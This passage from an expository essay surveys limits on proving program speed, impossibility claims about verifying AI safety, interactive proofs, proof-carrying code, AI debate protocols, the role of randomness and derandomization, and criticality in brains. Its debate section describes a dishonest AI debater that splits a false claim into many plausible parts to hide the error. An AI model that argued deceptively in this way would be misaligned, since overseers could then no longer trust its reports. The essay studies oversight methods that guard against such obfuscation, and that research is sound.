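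Some examples contain no proof search. Hromkovič (2015), in *Why the Concept of Computational Complexity is Hard for Verifiable Mathematics*, builds programs that run an unrelated machine m for as many steps as the input has symbols. If m halts in that time, the program uses a slow algorithm; otherwise it uses a fast one. For infinitely many choices of m, the machine never halts but no proof of this exists. The program is then always fast, but that cannot be proved either.

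Here too, cutting out the slow branch gives a program that is provably fast, but someone who receives the program without its history cannot know that the branch is dead. Sachse-Åkerlind makes a similar point about the programs that mathematicians use to define functions. Nobody can tell in general whether such a program is spoiled, and spoiled programs can be almost as fast as the best. Sachse-Åkerlind considers it only a hope that programs written in a natural way escape the problem. The risk is greater for a certifier who receives finished code from a stranger, or a trained network that nobody wrote line by line, than for a developer who writes a program and its proof together.

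### Where rewriting does not help

In the late 1970s Hartmanis proved a stronger result, about problems instead of single programs. For some computable limits t(n) on the number of steps, there are yes-or-no problems that some machine solves within the limit but that no machine *provably* solves within it.

So some problem can be solved within the time limit, but no machine that does so can be proved to stay within it. Rewriting the machine's program doesn't help, because the theorem covers every rewritten version. Of the results on provable speed, this comes closest to a real tradeoff between efficiency and verifiability. Sachse-Åkerlind also shows that loosening the limit may not be enough. For any computable way of loosening it, such as replacing t(n) with 2<sup>t(n)</sup>, there are infinitely many limits t for which some problem solvable within t is not provably solvable within the looser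 limit.

However, Sachse-Åkerlind proves that a looser limit does close the gap if it accounts for the work of computing t(n). So the limits that leave the gap open are, roughly, those that take far longer than t(n) steps to compute, and no engineer would put one in a specification. Ordinary limits, such as n² steps or ten milliseconds, are quick to compute, and a program can include a clock that stops it when the time is up. The program then provably keeps to the limit, apart from the steps the clock itself uses.

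A program can be written to keep provably to a natural memory limit without using extra memory, whereas keeping provably to a time limit may take some extra time. Hartmanis proved that P and F are identical for every memory limit that is at least n and equals the amount of memory some always-halting machine uses. The program can mark off the memory it may use, work inside it, and stop if it is about to go outside. The marks fit within the memory already allowed, whereas a clock adds steps of its own.

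Sachse-Åkerlind distinguishes a proof that a program keeps to its limit on all inputs longer than a stated length from a proof only that such a length exists. For infinitely many limits, every function computable within the limit has a proof that such a length exists, but some have no proof that states it. A proof that doesn't state the length is of little use to a certifier, because every input the system ever receives might be shorter than that length.

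### The price of insisting on proof

How much speed does someone lose by using only programs with proofs? Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives an answer in the form of an algorithm. It starts from any program or formal specification for a function, called p*, and computes the same function by doing three things at once:

- With 10% of its time, it goes through all possible proofs. It looks for a program p that provably computes the same function as p*, together with a provable limit t<sub>p</sub>(x) on the time that p takes on input x.
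- With another 10%, it works out these limits for the input it has been given.
- With the remaining 80%, it runs the program that has the lowest limit so far. It does this in periods that double in length, restarting each time with the best program found by then.

For every program p that has such proofs, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where time<sub>t<sub>p</sub></sub>(x) is the time it takes to compute the limit, and the constants d<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>p</sub> don't depend on x. The doubling periods waste up to a factor of four, and giving only 80% of the time to the third process turns the four into five.

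Nobody has to know p or its proofs in advance. Given the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n³ steps, the algorithm would find Strassen's method, which takes a constant multiple of n<sup>2.81</sup> steps. It would also find every faster method that mathematicians have since proved correct.

The drawback is the size of c<sub>p</sub>, which is about 40 × 2<sup>l+1</sup> multiplied by a term that grows like l², where l is the length in bits of the proof about p. A proof of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, yet its c<sub>p</sub> is more than 10<sup>300</sup> steps. A computer taking 10<sup>18</sup> steps every second since the Big Bang would have taken fewer than 10<sup>36</sup> by now. Hutter notes that the algorithm can keep its list of proofs from one input to the next, so it needs to take the c<sub>p</sub> steps only once. They then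 count toward K, the one-off work of checking in the verification overhead, but 10<sup>300</sup> steps divided by any realistic number of runs is still far too many per run. Hutter suggests replacing the blind search with a proper theorem prover, which might reduce the constant.

Hutter's result weakens the idea that fast programs must be too long and intricate to verify. For any p*, there is a program that meets the time bound above and is only a fixed amount longer than the shortest program provably equivalent to p*. If the bound needs to hold only for large enough inputs, making the program longer gives no further benefit.

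Hutter's algorithm is itself an oddity of the type Case and Ralston describe. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to him that its correctness cannot be proved in the formal system whose proofs it searches. With such a proof, the system would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

The factor of 5 compares Hutter's algorithm only with programs that have proofs. Other programs might be much faster, and Blum's speed-up theorem shows that for some functions they are. For any computable amount of speed-up, however large, some function has the property that every program computing it is slower by at least that amount than another program computing it, on all but finitely many inputs. If the speed-up is exponential, the second program takes at most 20 steps on any of these inputs where the first takes a million. The second program can be sped up in the same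 way, and so on without end, so the function has no fastest program.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft show in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* that, however much faster one computer is than another, there are functions it cannot compute any faster. For every program that computes such a function on the fast computer, some other program finishes sooner even on the slow one. They add that not every function behaves like this.

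Hutter's algorithm is itself a program, so for one of Blum's functions some other program is faster by far more than a constant factor. That program cannot have a proof of correctness, because otherwise Hutter's algorithm would eventually have found it and run within a constant factor of its speed. For such functions, there is no limit to how much speed is lost by requiring a proof.

This theorem supports the tradeoff, but only in a limited way. Blum's functions are artificial, built by the same kind of diagonal argument as Lloyd's contrarian decider. The programs in the endless sequence also keep getting longer, and no algorithm can produce the sequence. Only finitely many programs fit on a bounded agent's machine, so the sequence has to stop somewhere, and one of the programs that fit is the best. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a machine of fixed size loses anything by running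 only programs with proofs.

### Two impossibility claims from 2026

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify every safe case once the cases become complex enough. A case x records an input, the system's output and the policy that the output should obey. Its Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so it is higher for a random-looking case than for a regular one. Hasan assumes that the proof system is fixed and sound, and that safe cases make up at least some fixed fraction of all cases of length m, for infinitely many m.

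For large enough n, the system proves no statement of the form "x obeys the policy and K(x) > n". If it did, a short program could go through the proofs in order, find the first that ends in such a statement, and print its x. The program would need a fixed number of bits plus roughly log n more to record n, and this total is less than n once n is large. So K(x) would be less than n, contradicting the proved statement.

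That argument is sound, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that the system cannot certify all complex safe cases as safe. The only difficulty is proving K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a proof system can't do this for large n, whatever else the statement includes. Suppose the policy is that the output must be an even number. Half of all outputs comply, and most of those are as complex as strings of their length can be. A verifier can certify each one by checking its last digit, even though it can't prove that the output is complex.

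Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is a good idea, but if the conclusion were right, it would also fail in the complex cases, because the verifier would need a proof that its own formal system doesn't contain.

In the June 2026 paper discussed in the first section, Gumbau Mezquita also claims that, even for systems that do not rewrite themselves, no verifier of general AI can be infallible (approving only safe systems), complete (approving all safe systems) and tractable (always finishing in polynomial time) all at once. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

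For unlimited inputs, this is Rice's theorem. For finite ones, Gumbau Mezquita uses two other results. Checking a system in one fixed, finite environment is decidable, but for the hardest safety specifications it is PSPACE-hard. No polynomial-time method therefore exists for those specifications if P ≠ PSPACE, which nearly all complexity theorists believe. Checking that a property holds on *every* finite hardware configuration is undecidable, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. His proof encodes a machine's run as a logical formula that some finite structure satisfies exactly when the machine halts.

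The claim assumes that the verifier must give an exact verdict on every system in a very broad class. Engineers usually give up completeness. A compiler's type checker, for example, quickly rejects programs that might misuse their data, along with some that would have run well. Programmers then rewrite the rejected programs, much as the cap rewrites p. How much performance they lose by rewriting is what matters in practice, and it can't be inferred from the three-way impossibility.

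A certifier can also approve a single hardware configuration and require a new certificate before any change, so a buyer doesn't need a guarantee for every possible configuration. Gumbau Mezquita demands that guarantee because a self-modifying system might turn into any of them.

### Checking answers instead of programs

All these theorems concern proofs about programs. Often, though, it is enough to check each answer, even if the program that produced it is unpredictable or hasn't been proved correct.

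Levin search, which Hutter's algorithm partly builds on, solves problems whose answers are easy to check. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving a program of length l a share 2<sup>−l</sup> of the time. It tests every output and stops at the first correct one. The programs don't need proofs of correctness, because the test catches every wrong output. The search takes 2<sup>l</sup> times as long as running the successful program alone, where l is that program's length.

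When an answer isn't easy to check on its own, it may help to supply a certificate, which is extra information that lets someone check the answer with little computation. If a program reports that 8,051 is not prime, it can add that 8,051 = 83 × 97, which anyone can confirm with one multiplication. Finding the factors of a large number may take enormous work, but only the supplier has to do it. Some checks need no certificate, such as Freivalds' randomised test for matrix products.

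A round trip through a set of towns is a short certificate that a trip of that length is possible. Nobody knows of a certificate that is always short for the claim that no shorter trip exists, or for the claim that an agent will never do something in any of a vast number of situations.

**Interactive proofs** deal with some of these cases by letting the checker ask questions and choose them at random. Suppose a supplier claims that a polynomial g of 30 variables adds up to H when every variable takes the values 0 and 1 in all combinations. That is a sum of about a billion terms. A method called the sum-check protocol lets a checker test the claim without adding them up:

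1. The supplier sends a polynomial g<sub>1</sub> in the first variable alone, claiming that it is the sum of g over all values of the other 29.
2. The checker confirms that g<sub>1</sub>(0) + g<sub>1</sub>(1) = H, then picks a random number r<sub>1</sub> and asks the supplier to show that g<sub>1</sub>(r<sub>1</sub>) is the right sum when the first variable equals r<sub>1</sub>.
3. They repeat this for each remaining variable. At the end there is nothing left to sum, and the checker works out g once, at the 30 random numbers.

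All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime q. A supplier who starts with a false H must send a false polynomial in some round, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. The chance that the false H is accepted is therefore at most 30d/q. With d = 2 and q around 10<sup>18</sup>, this is less than one in 10<sup>16</sup>.

In 1990, Adi Shamir built on this protocol to show that a checker working in polynomial time can verify any claim in PSPACE, given a powerful enough supplier and a tiny chance of error. This class includes Franco and Gershenson's problem of judging agents with limited context and running time, and at least some of the fixed-environment problems that Gumbau Mezquita describes as intractable. The checker needs little computing power, but the supplier may still need exponential time.

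The supplier's work is moderate for many ordinary computations. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed in 2008 that, when a computation splits well into parallel parts, the supplier needs only polynomially more work than the computation itself, and the checker's work grows little faster than the length of the input. Such an interactive proof shows that the program's output was computed correctly, but not that the program was a good one to run.

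**Proof-carrying code** applies the idea of a certificate to a program's behaviour. The user publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory the code may read and write. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the policy, and a small, trusted program checks the proof before the code runs. Necula and Lee tested this in 1996 with network traffic filters that ran inside an operating system. Each proof was checked once, in one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed without any safety checks. Producing the proofs was the hard part. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the checker may reject safe code that lacks a valid proof.

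All of these methods need an exact statement of what the user wants. A proof that a pump follows its dosing formula is no help if the formula is wrong for the patient. Hutter acknowledges that the speed theorem also does not help with poorly specified problems. People increasingly want AI to produce outputs such as good medical recommendations and honest summaries, but they can't formally define them.

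**Debate** is an attempt to use human judgement in place of the formal statement. In a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge who could not have answered it alone. The original theory assumed that the honest debater had an enormous amount of computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that requirement for questions that can be settled by a step-by-step computation in which some steps call for human judgement. One debater sets out the steps and the other disputes one, so the judge needs to check only that step. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of work, even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T, at least when those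 judgements are not random.

This works only if the honest debater can carry out the computation. A dishonest debater may break a false claim into hundreds of plausible smaller claims such that neither side can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, changes the rules to prevent this. One debater splits the claim into parts, and the other gives each part a probability of being true. The first debater must then pick one of those probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. The second debater only has to give probabilities that the first can't fault, which doesn't require finding the false part. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, provided that small errors in the probabilities make little difference to the final answer. A conclusion that rests on many independent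 pieces of evidence is more likely to meet this condition than a long mathematical proof, which a single false step can ruin.

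## What random choices buy, and whether they can be removed

The sum-check protocol works only because the supplier can't foresee the checker's random numbers. Many other programs also make random choices, and nobody can predict exactly what they will do from their code and input alone. If bounded agents need randomness to perform well, then an efficient agent can't be predicted exactly, even if it is simple enough to understand completely. The strength of this argument for the tradeoff depends on how much computation randomness saves and whether a deterministic program could save as much.

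### Comparing two files

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a file of n bits and want to find out whether the files are identical, using as little communication as possible. Without randomness they must exchange about n bits in the worst case, as many as it takes to send a whole file. If Alice sends fewer than n bits, there are fewer possible messages than possible files, so at least two files lead to the same message. If Bob holds one of those two, he can't tell which of them Alice has. A similar argument covers conversations in which both of them send messages.

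With randomness, a small multiple of log n bits is enough. Alice treats her file as a large number a, picks a random prime p from a suitable range, and sends p and the remainder when a is divided by p. Bob compares this "fingerprint" with the remainder when his own number, b, is divided by p. Identical files always match, and different files match only if p divides a − b. That difference is smaller than 2<sup>n</sup>, so it has fewer than n different prime factors, which means fewer than n of the primes Alice might pick can produce a false match.

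For one-gigabyte files, n is eight billion. There are about 4.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> primes below 2<sup>64</sup>. If Alice picks one of them at random, she sends only 128 bits, and the chance of missing a difference is less than one in 50 million.

Always using the same prime would not work as well, because someone who knew it could add it to Alice's number and get a different file with the same fingerprint.

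The random choices prevent an observer from predicting which bits Alice will send, but the observer can still predict what Bob will conclude because he is almost always right.

### Deciding with very little memory

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied a machine that receives a long series of independent observations and has to decide which of two known probability distributions they come from. The machine can't store the observations and has only m memory states. After each observation, it moves to a new state by a fixed rule, which may involve chance. P(e) is the long-run probability that its decision is wrong.

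Hellman and Cover proved in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (1971) that randomization can save an arbitrarily large amount of memory. For any finite m and any δ > 0, there are problems on which every deterministic machine with m states has an error probability of at least ½ − δ, while the best randomized machine with only two states has an error probability of at most δ. For example, a deterministic machine with a million states may do little better than guessing on a problem that a randomized machine with one bit of memory nearly always gets right.

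A factory shows how this can happen. Suppose a production line is either sound, with one faulty item in a billion, or broken, with one in 100,000, and that both are equally likely. A randomized machine with two states, "sound" and "broken", can follow two rules:

- After a faulty item, go to "broken".
- After a good item, go from "broken" to "sound" with a probability of one in ten million.

Faulty items are a hundred times as frequent as these random switches on a broken line and a hundredth as frequent on a sound line, so the machine spends about 99% of its time in the state that matches the line, "broken" or "sound".

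A deterministic machine has to count instead. It could answer "sound" after 500,000 good items in a row and "broken" otherwise. This would be wrong less than 1% of the time, but it takes about half a million states, or 19 bits. A machine with ten states would enter a loop during a long run of good items, so it couldn't distinguish a run of a thousand from a run of a million.

A machine with half a million states needs only 19 bits of memory, compared with one bit for a two-state machine. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that every problem of this kind has a fixed number b such that, for any B, the best deterministic machine with B + b bits makes fewer errors than the best randomized machine with B bits. For machines with a lot of memory, b extra bits are negligible.

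*Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, 2020) shows that a machine's error falls exponentially as it gains states, and that the rate for randomized machines can exceed the rate for deterministic ones by an arbitrarily large factor. This is compatible with the earlier result, though it seems to conflict with it, because a deterministic machine that needs r times as many states to match a randomized one needs only log<sub>2</sub> r more bits. The number of extra bits is fixed for each problem but has no upper limit across all problems.

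The coin flips also need memory, an objection Chandrasekaran raised to Cover and Hellman's related work on choosing between two slot machines. To get an event with a probability of roughly one in ten million from a fair coin, the factory machine can wait for 23 heads in a row. Counting them takes about five bits, so the randomized machine needs about six bits in all.

This is a case of the tradeoff for an agent with very little memory. Nobody can predict with certainty which state the randomized machine will be in, and a deterministic machine that performed as well would need roughly three times the memory. Statistical prediction requires no extra resources, though, since a few lines of arithmetic give the randomized machine's error rate.

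### Playing against an opponent

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If you show heads with probability p, an opponent who knows p can win with probability equal to the larger of p and 1 − p, which is smallest when p = ½. If you use a deterministic program, an opponent with a copy of it and enough computing time can win every round.

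A mixed strategy chooses between moves at random. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in every finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees the best average result they can secure against any opponent.

Randomness saved a resource in the file and factory examples, but in matching pennies the benefit is unpredictability itself. More memory can't replace it if the opponent can copy that memory too. Some animals switch to random behaviour when a rival keeps predicting their moves, and some processor designers randomize caches to make attacks harder.

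However, a random player's total wins are easier to predict than those of a player who looks for patterns. Over 10,000 rounds, a player who flips a fair coin will win between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time against any opponent. To forecast the pattern-seeking player's wins, we would also have to model the opponent.

### Whether noise ever beats thought

In the 2008 essay *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky argued that randomness has no power of its own. A random search needs about 4,096 attempts to find something that only one attempt in 4,096 would produce. In Yudkowsky's view, adding randomness can improve a program only if some part of it was doing worse than random.

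Yudkowsky gives the example of a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A program that enters 0-0-0-0 over and over will probably never open it. Entering random combinations takes 160,000 attempts on average, while trying the combinations in order takes only about 80,000 on average and never more than 160,000.

A sequel, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, takes on a result that seems to contradict this. A program hears yes-or-no predictions from n experts every day. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, and the program halves the weight after each mistake. The deterministic version gives the answer with more total weight behind it, while the randomized version picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the weight. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the standard bounds are:

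| Version | Limit on the program's mistakes | With 16 experts and m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.41 (m + log<sub>2</sub> n) | 250 |
| Randomized, on average | 1.39m + 2 ln n | 144 |

Yudkowsky responds to such results by looking for a stupid step in the deterministic version or a hidden disadvantage in the randomized one. One commenter doubted that the two bounds were comparable. The weights change the same way in both versions, but the randomized bound is an average. In a true worst case, the random choices would also all turn out badly.

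The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson answered Yudkowsky with a different example. A string of a million bits contains exactly 250,000 ones, all in the left half or all in the right half. To find out which half, any deterministic program must read 250,001 bits in the worst case, because the first 250,000 it reads may all be zeros. A program that reads bits at random has a one-in-four chance of finding a one on each read, so it needs four reads on average, whatever the string.

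Yudkowsky's defenders replied that a sensible deterministic program is slow on very few strings, and that these would rarely come up unless an adversary chose them. *Can noise have power?*, a later discussion of the dispute, cites with approval one commenter's comparison of randomness to poison, which can benefit you only if you use it on others.

Yudkowsky is right about randomized programs that make all their coin flips at the start, if you know how likely each input is. Running such a program amounts to picking a deterministic program at random, so its expected score is an average of the deterministic programs' expected scores. At least one of those programs must therefore do as well as the randomized one.

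The argument fails if an adversary chooses the input after reading the program, as in Aaronson's example, because each deterministic program may have its own bad input. Even with no adversary, the argument doesn't show which deterministic program is good, and finding it may take more computation than the coin flips would save.

Hellman and Cover's machines are harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view, because there is no adversary and the probabilities are known. The factory machine still does better with randomness, because it makes new coin flips as it goes. A deterministic machine with the flips fixed in advance would have to store a long list of them, which doesn't fit in one bit of memory. Randomness gives no advantage to a reasoner with unlimited time and memory in a world whose probabilities it knows, but it can help a bounded agent.

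Another reader of Yudkowsky's sequel raised the problem of testing experts' claims about a huge population. A tester can check only a sample, and a random sample is the least likely to favour any particular expert. If 300 randomly chosen cases contain no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, whatever the population looks like. A fixed list of 300 cases doesn't give this guarantee, because someone may have prepared for those cases.

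### Removing the randomness

Derandomization replaces an algorithm's random choices with deterministic ones while limiting the increase in resources used, usually time. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that deterministic programs can solve in polynomial time. BPP is the class that randomized programs can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most ⅓ on every input. The exact figure doesn't matter, because running a program many times and taking the majority answer reduces the error. Most complexity theorists believe that P = BPP, which would mean that removing the randomness from such a program never requires more than a polynomial increase in time.

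The crude way to remove randomness from a program is to run it on every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. A program that flips 1,000 coins would need about 10<sup>301</sup> runs. A pseudorandom generator makes this manageable by stretching a short seed into a long string of bits that can replace the coin flips with little change in the program's error rate. If the seed has 20 bits, about a million runs cover every seed, and the majority answer is always right.

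Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1997 how to build such generators from a sufficiently hard problem. Suppose that programs can solve some problem in time 2<sup>O(n)</sup>, but that for some ε > 0 and all large enough n, every circuit of logic gates that solves it for inputs of length n has at least 2<sup>εn</sup> gates. Then P = BPP, so every BPP algorithm can be replaced by a polynomial-time algorithm that uses no randomness. Their generator makes its bits from answers to the hard problem. If a fast program could tell those bits from random ones, it could be turned into a small circuit for the problem, which the assumption rules out.

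Nobody has proved that such a problem exists. In *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026), Faisal reports that an OpenAI model had just found the first circuit lower bound of its kind to grow faster than the length of the input. The bound applies to deciding whether all the items in a list are different. It is n times a power of log n, which is far below 2<sup>εn</sup>.

Widely trusted hardness assumptions can also turn out to be false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis stated that 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying logical conditions, always takes exponential time. The premise of Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem is still plausible, because it requires only that some problem in a much larger class be hard,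 not 3-SAT itself.

P = BPP was still an open question in early December 2026. Clemens Lautemann proved that BPP lies in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a proof used as an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). His result implies that P = BPP if P = NP, so disproving P = BPP would also prove P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow wrote on December 3 that he did not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by man or machine.

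Researchers removed randomness from several narrower kinds of computation in 2026. In June, five of them derandomized a parallel algorithm from the 1980s that pairs off two groups so that everybody gets an acceptable partner (Aaronson 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). Like the original, the new algorithm needs only a power of log n steps, given enough processors.

In October, OpenAI proved that if a randomized program can solve a yes-or-no problem with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, a deterministic program can solve it with at most a constant factor more memory. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists this as a full derandomization of randomized log space. The result doesn't contradict Hellman and Cover, because a constant factor in bits can be a huge factor in states. Going from one bit to 19, for example, raises the number of states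 from two to about half a million.

A deterministic linear-time algorithm appeared in November for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Previously, only a randomized algorithm had been that fast, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes matching it deterministically as a huge open problem for decades. For this problem, randomness saves at most a constant factor in running time.

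These results weaken the case that efficient algorithms need randomness, but a polynomial increase in time can still be impractical. Trying a million seeds makes an algorithm about a million times slower, which hardly any engineer would accept. Even if P = BPP, Alice and Bob would still need n bits without randomness, because the proof doesn't depend on how fast they compute. P = BPP wouldn't help in matching pennies either, because an opponent could run the derandomized player to predict its moves.

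### Random methods with repeatable answers

An auditor can often accept random choices as long as they don't affect the result. Eran Gat and Shafi Goldwasser introduced pseudodeterministic algorithms in 2011, which make random choices but give the same answer to the same input almost every time.

Yes-or-no questions have only one right answer, so any reliable algorithm for them is already pseudodeterministic. Problems with many acceptable answers are harder. About one in 230 numbers with a hundred digits is prime, so a program that tests random ones soon finds a prime, but two runs will almost never find the same one. A pseudodeterministic algorithm must return the same prime on almost every run. In 2023, Lijie Chen and colleagues found such an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and works for infinitely many lengths, though not necessarily all.

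An observer can predict a pseudodeterministic algorithm's output by running the algorithm once, without knowing the random choices used in the real run. If the usual answer comes up in 99.9% of runs, the two runs will agree at least 99.8% of the time.

### Seeds and keys

Most programs that make random choices use a pseudorandom generator, which starts from a seed. If the operator records the seed and the inputs, an auditor can rerun the same program and reproduce every choice. An opponent who lacks the seed still can't predict the choices.

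Pseudorandom functions, cryptographic functions whose outputs nobody can guess without the key, make this arrangement more convenient. Let F<sub>k</sub> be such a function with a secret key k of perhaps 128 bits. In round t of matching pennies, the player computes F<sub>k</sub>(t) and shows heads if the last bit is 0. An auditor who knows k can list the player's next thousand moves, while an opponent who doesn't know it will win about half the rounds.

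The auditor still has to check that the operator didn't pick a convenient seed. An operator who tries several thousand seeds will probably find one that produces a one-in-a-thousand event. To prevent this, the operator can first commit to a secret number by publishing an encoded version that nobody can read or change later. The auditor then supplies a second number, and the program combines the two into its seed, so neither side can control the result alone.

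All this assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which is unproved and would require P ≠ NP. An opponent with a fast enough algorithm could learn to predict the player without the key.

Pseudorandom functions also show that unpredictability takes little computation and is no evidence that a system is capable. A programmer can write one in a few dozen lines, and an ordinary processor can evaluate it millions of times a second. Its outputs are about as hard to predict as those of anything people know how to build, yet it can't plan, learn or play a game. If a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses uses a pseudorandom function to choose between equally good moves, its moves become harder to predict, but it plays no better and still provably never loses.

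### Checking a matrix product

Randomness can also make verification cheaper. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices without multiplying them. Suppose a supplier is given two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C as their product. The checker does the following:

1. Pick a random column r of n numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Br, and then multiply A by the result to get A(Br).
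3. Compute Cr, and reject C if it differs from A(Br).

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes about n² steps, so the whole round takes a small multiple of n². A correct C always passes. For an incorrect one, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of C should be 50. If r = (1, 1), then A(Br) = (41, 93) but Cr = (41, 94), so the checker rejects C. If r = (1, 0), both equal (19, 43), and the checker misses the error. The checker catches this error exactly when the second number in r is 1, which happens half the time.

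If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. With the other numbers in r held fixed, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr, so at most one of the two values can make that entry zero. Each round therefore misses the error with probability at most ½, and k independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/2<sup>k</sup>.

Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows by the schoolbook method takes about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations. Twenty rounds of checking take about 1.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error. The supplier can use any multiplication program unchanged, so the verification overhead is about 0.006.

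Until recently, nobody knew whether checking would keep this advantage over the best possible multiplication program. In August 2026 the fastest known method took about n<sup>2.371</sup> operations, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), and many researchers expected the exponent to fall to 2. Computing the product would then have taken almost as few operations as checking it. In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. As Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted.

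Checking therefore takes asymptotically fewer operations than computing the product, by a factor that grows like n<sup>1/4</sup>. This factor grows slowly, but checking can take fewer operations even at moderate sizes. If the checker picks the numbers in r from a million values instead of two, a single round misses an error at most once in a million times. That round takes 3n² multiplications, fewer than the proven minimum for computing the product when n exceeds about 1,300.

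The error bound holds for every A, B and C, even a C that a dishonest supplier designed to pass, because the only randomness is in the checker's choice of r. Randomized smoothing, which proves properties of neural networks by adding noise to their inputs, also uses randomness to get a guarantee. But Freivalds' checker must keep r secret until the supplier has delivered C. In the example above, a supplier who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C and still pass.

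## Whether brains compute best near a critical point

Brains are bounded agents that nobody designed, so they offer a different kind of evidence about the tradeoff. Many physicists and neuroscientists think that brains compute best near criticality, the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that grows without limit. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, the neuroscientist Keith Hengen calls criticality "the optimal computational state of the brain". On this view, the resource is the number of neurons, and a network of a given size can detect, remember and learn more near the critical point than away from it.

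Small disturbances can have very large effects near a critical point. If brains must be near criticality to compute well, an efficient brain may have to be hard to predict. But brains might compute well without being critical, and critical activity in single neurons might still produce predictable behaviour.

### Cascades of spikes

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and one spike can help trigger others. The simplest model of this is a branching process, in which each spike triggers m others on average. The critical point is m = 1, below which every cascade of spikes dies out and above which some cascades grow without limit.

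Suppose the number of spikes that each spike triggers follows a Poisson distribution, which suits a neuron that contacts thousands of others and has a small chance of setting off each one. The first spike leads to m spikes on average, then m<sup>2</sup>, then m<sup>3</sup>, so for m below 1 the mean size of a cascade is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}, \qquad \text{with variance } \frac{m}{(1-m)^3}.$$

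| m | Mean size | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 350 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 9.9 |

Cascades become larger as m approaches 1, and their sizes vary more relative to the mean. Even at m = 0.98, about 38% of cascades end with the first spike, while a few reach thousands of spikes.

At the critical point, every cascade still dies out eventually, but the mean size is infinite. The chance that a cascade reaches at least s spikes is about 0.8/√s, so 8% reach a hundred spikes and 0.8% reach ten thousand. Multiplying s by a hundred always divides that chance by ten. This distribution is a power law, which has no typical size.

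Statistical prediction therefore gets harder near the critical point. The error rates of the randomized machines in the last section, by contrast, could be calculated in a few lines. To estimate the mean cascade size with a standard error of 1%, an observer needs 90,000 cascades at m = 0.90 and 490,000 at m = 0.98. Small errors in m also matter more. Raising m from 0.90 to 0.91 increases the mean from 10 to 11, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it. Some statistics, such as how often a cascade exceeds a hundred spikes, remain easy to estimate even at m = 1.

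### Avalanches in brain tissue

In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported cascades of this kind in slices of rat cortex. They grew seven slices on grids of 60 electrodes and recorded them for a total of 70 hours. Each electrode picked up the combined signal of nearby neurons. Beggs and Plenz divided the recordings into time bins of a few milliseconds and defined an avalanche as a run of active bins between two empty ones.

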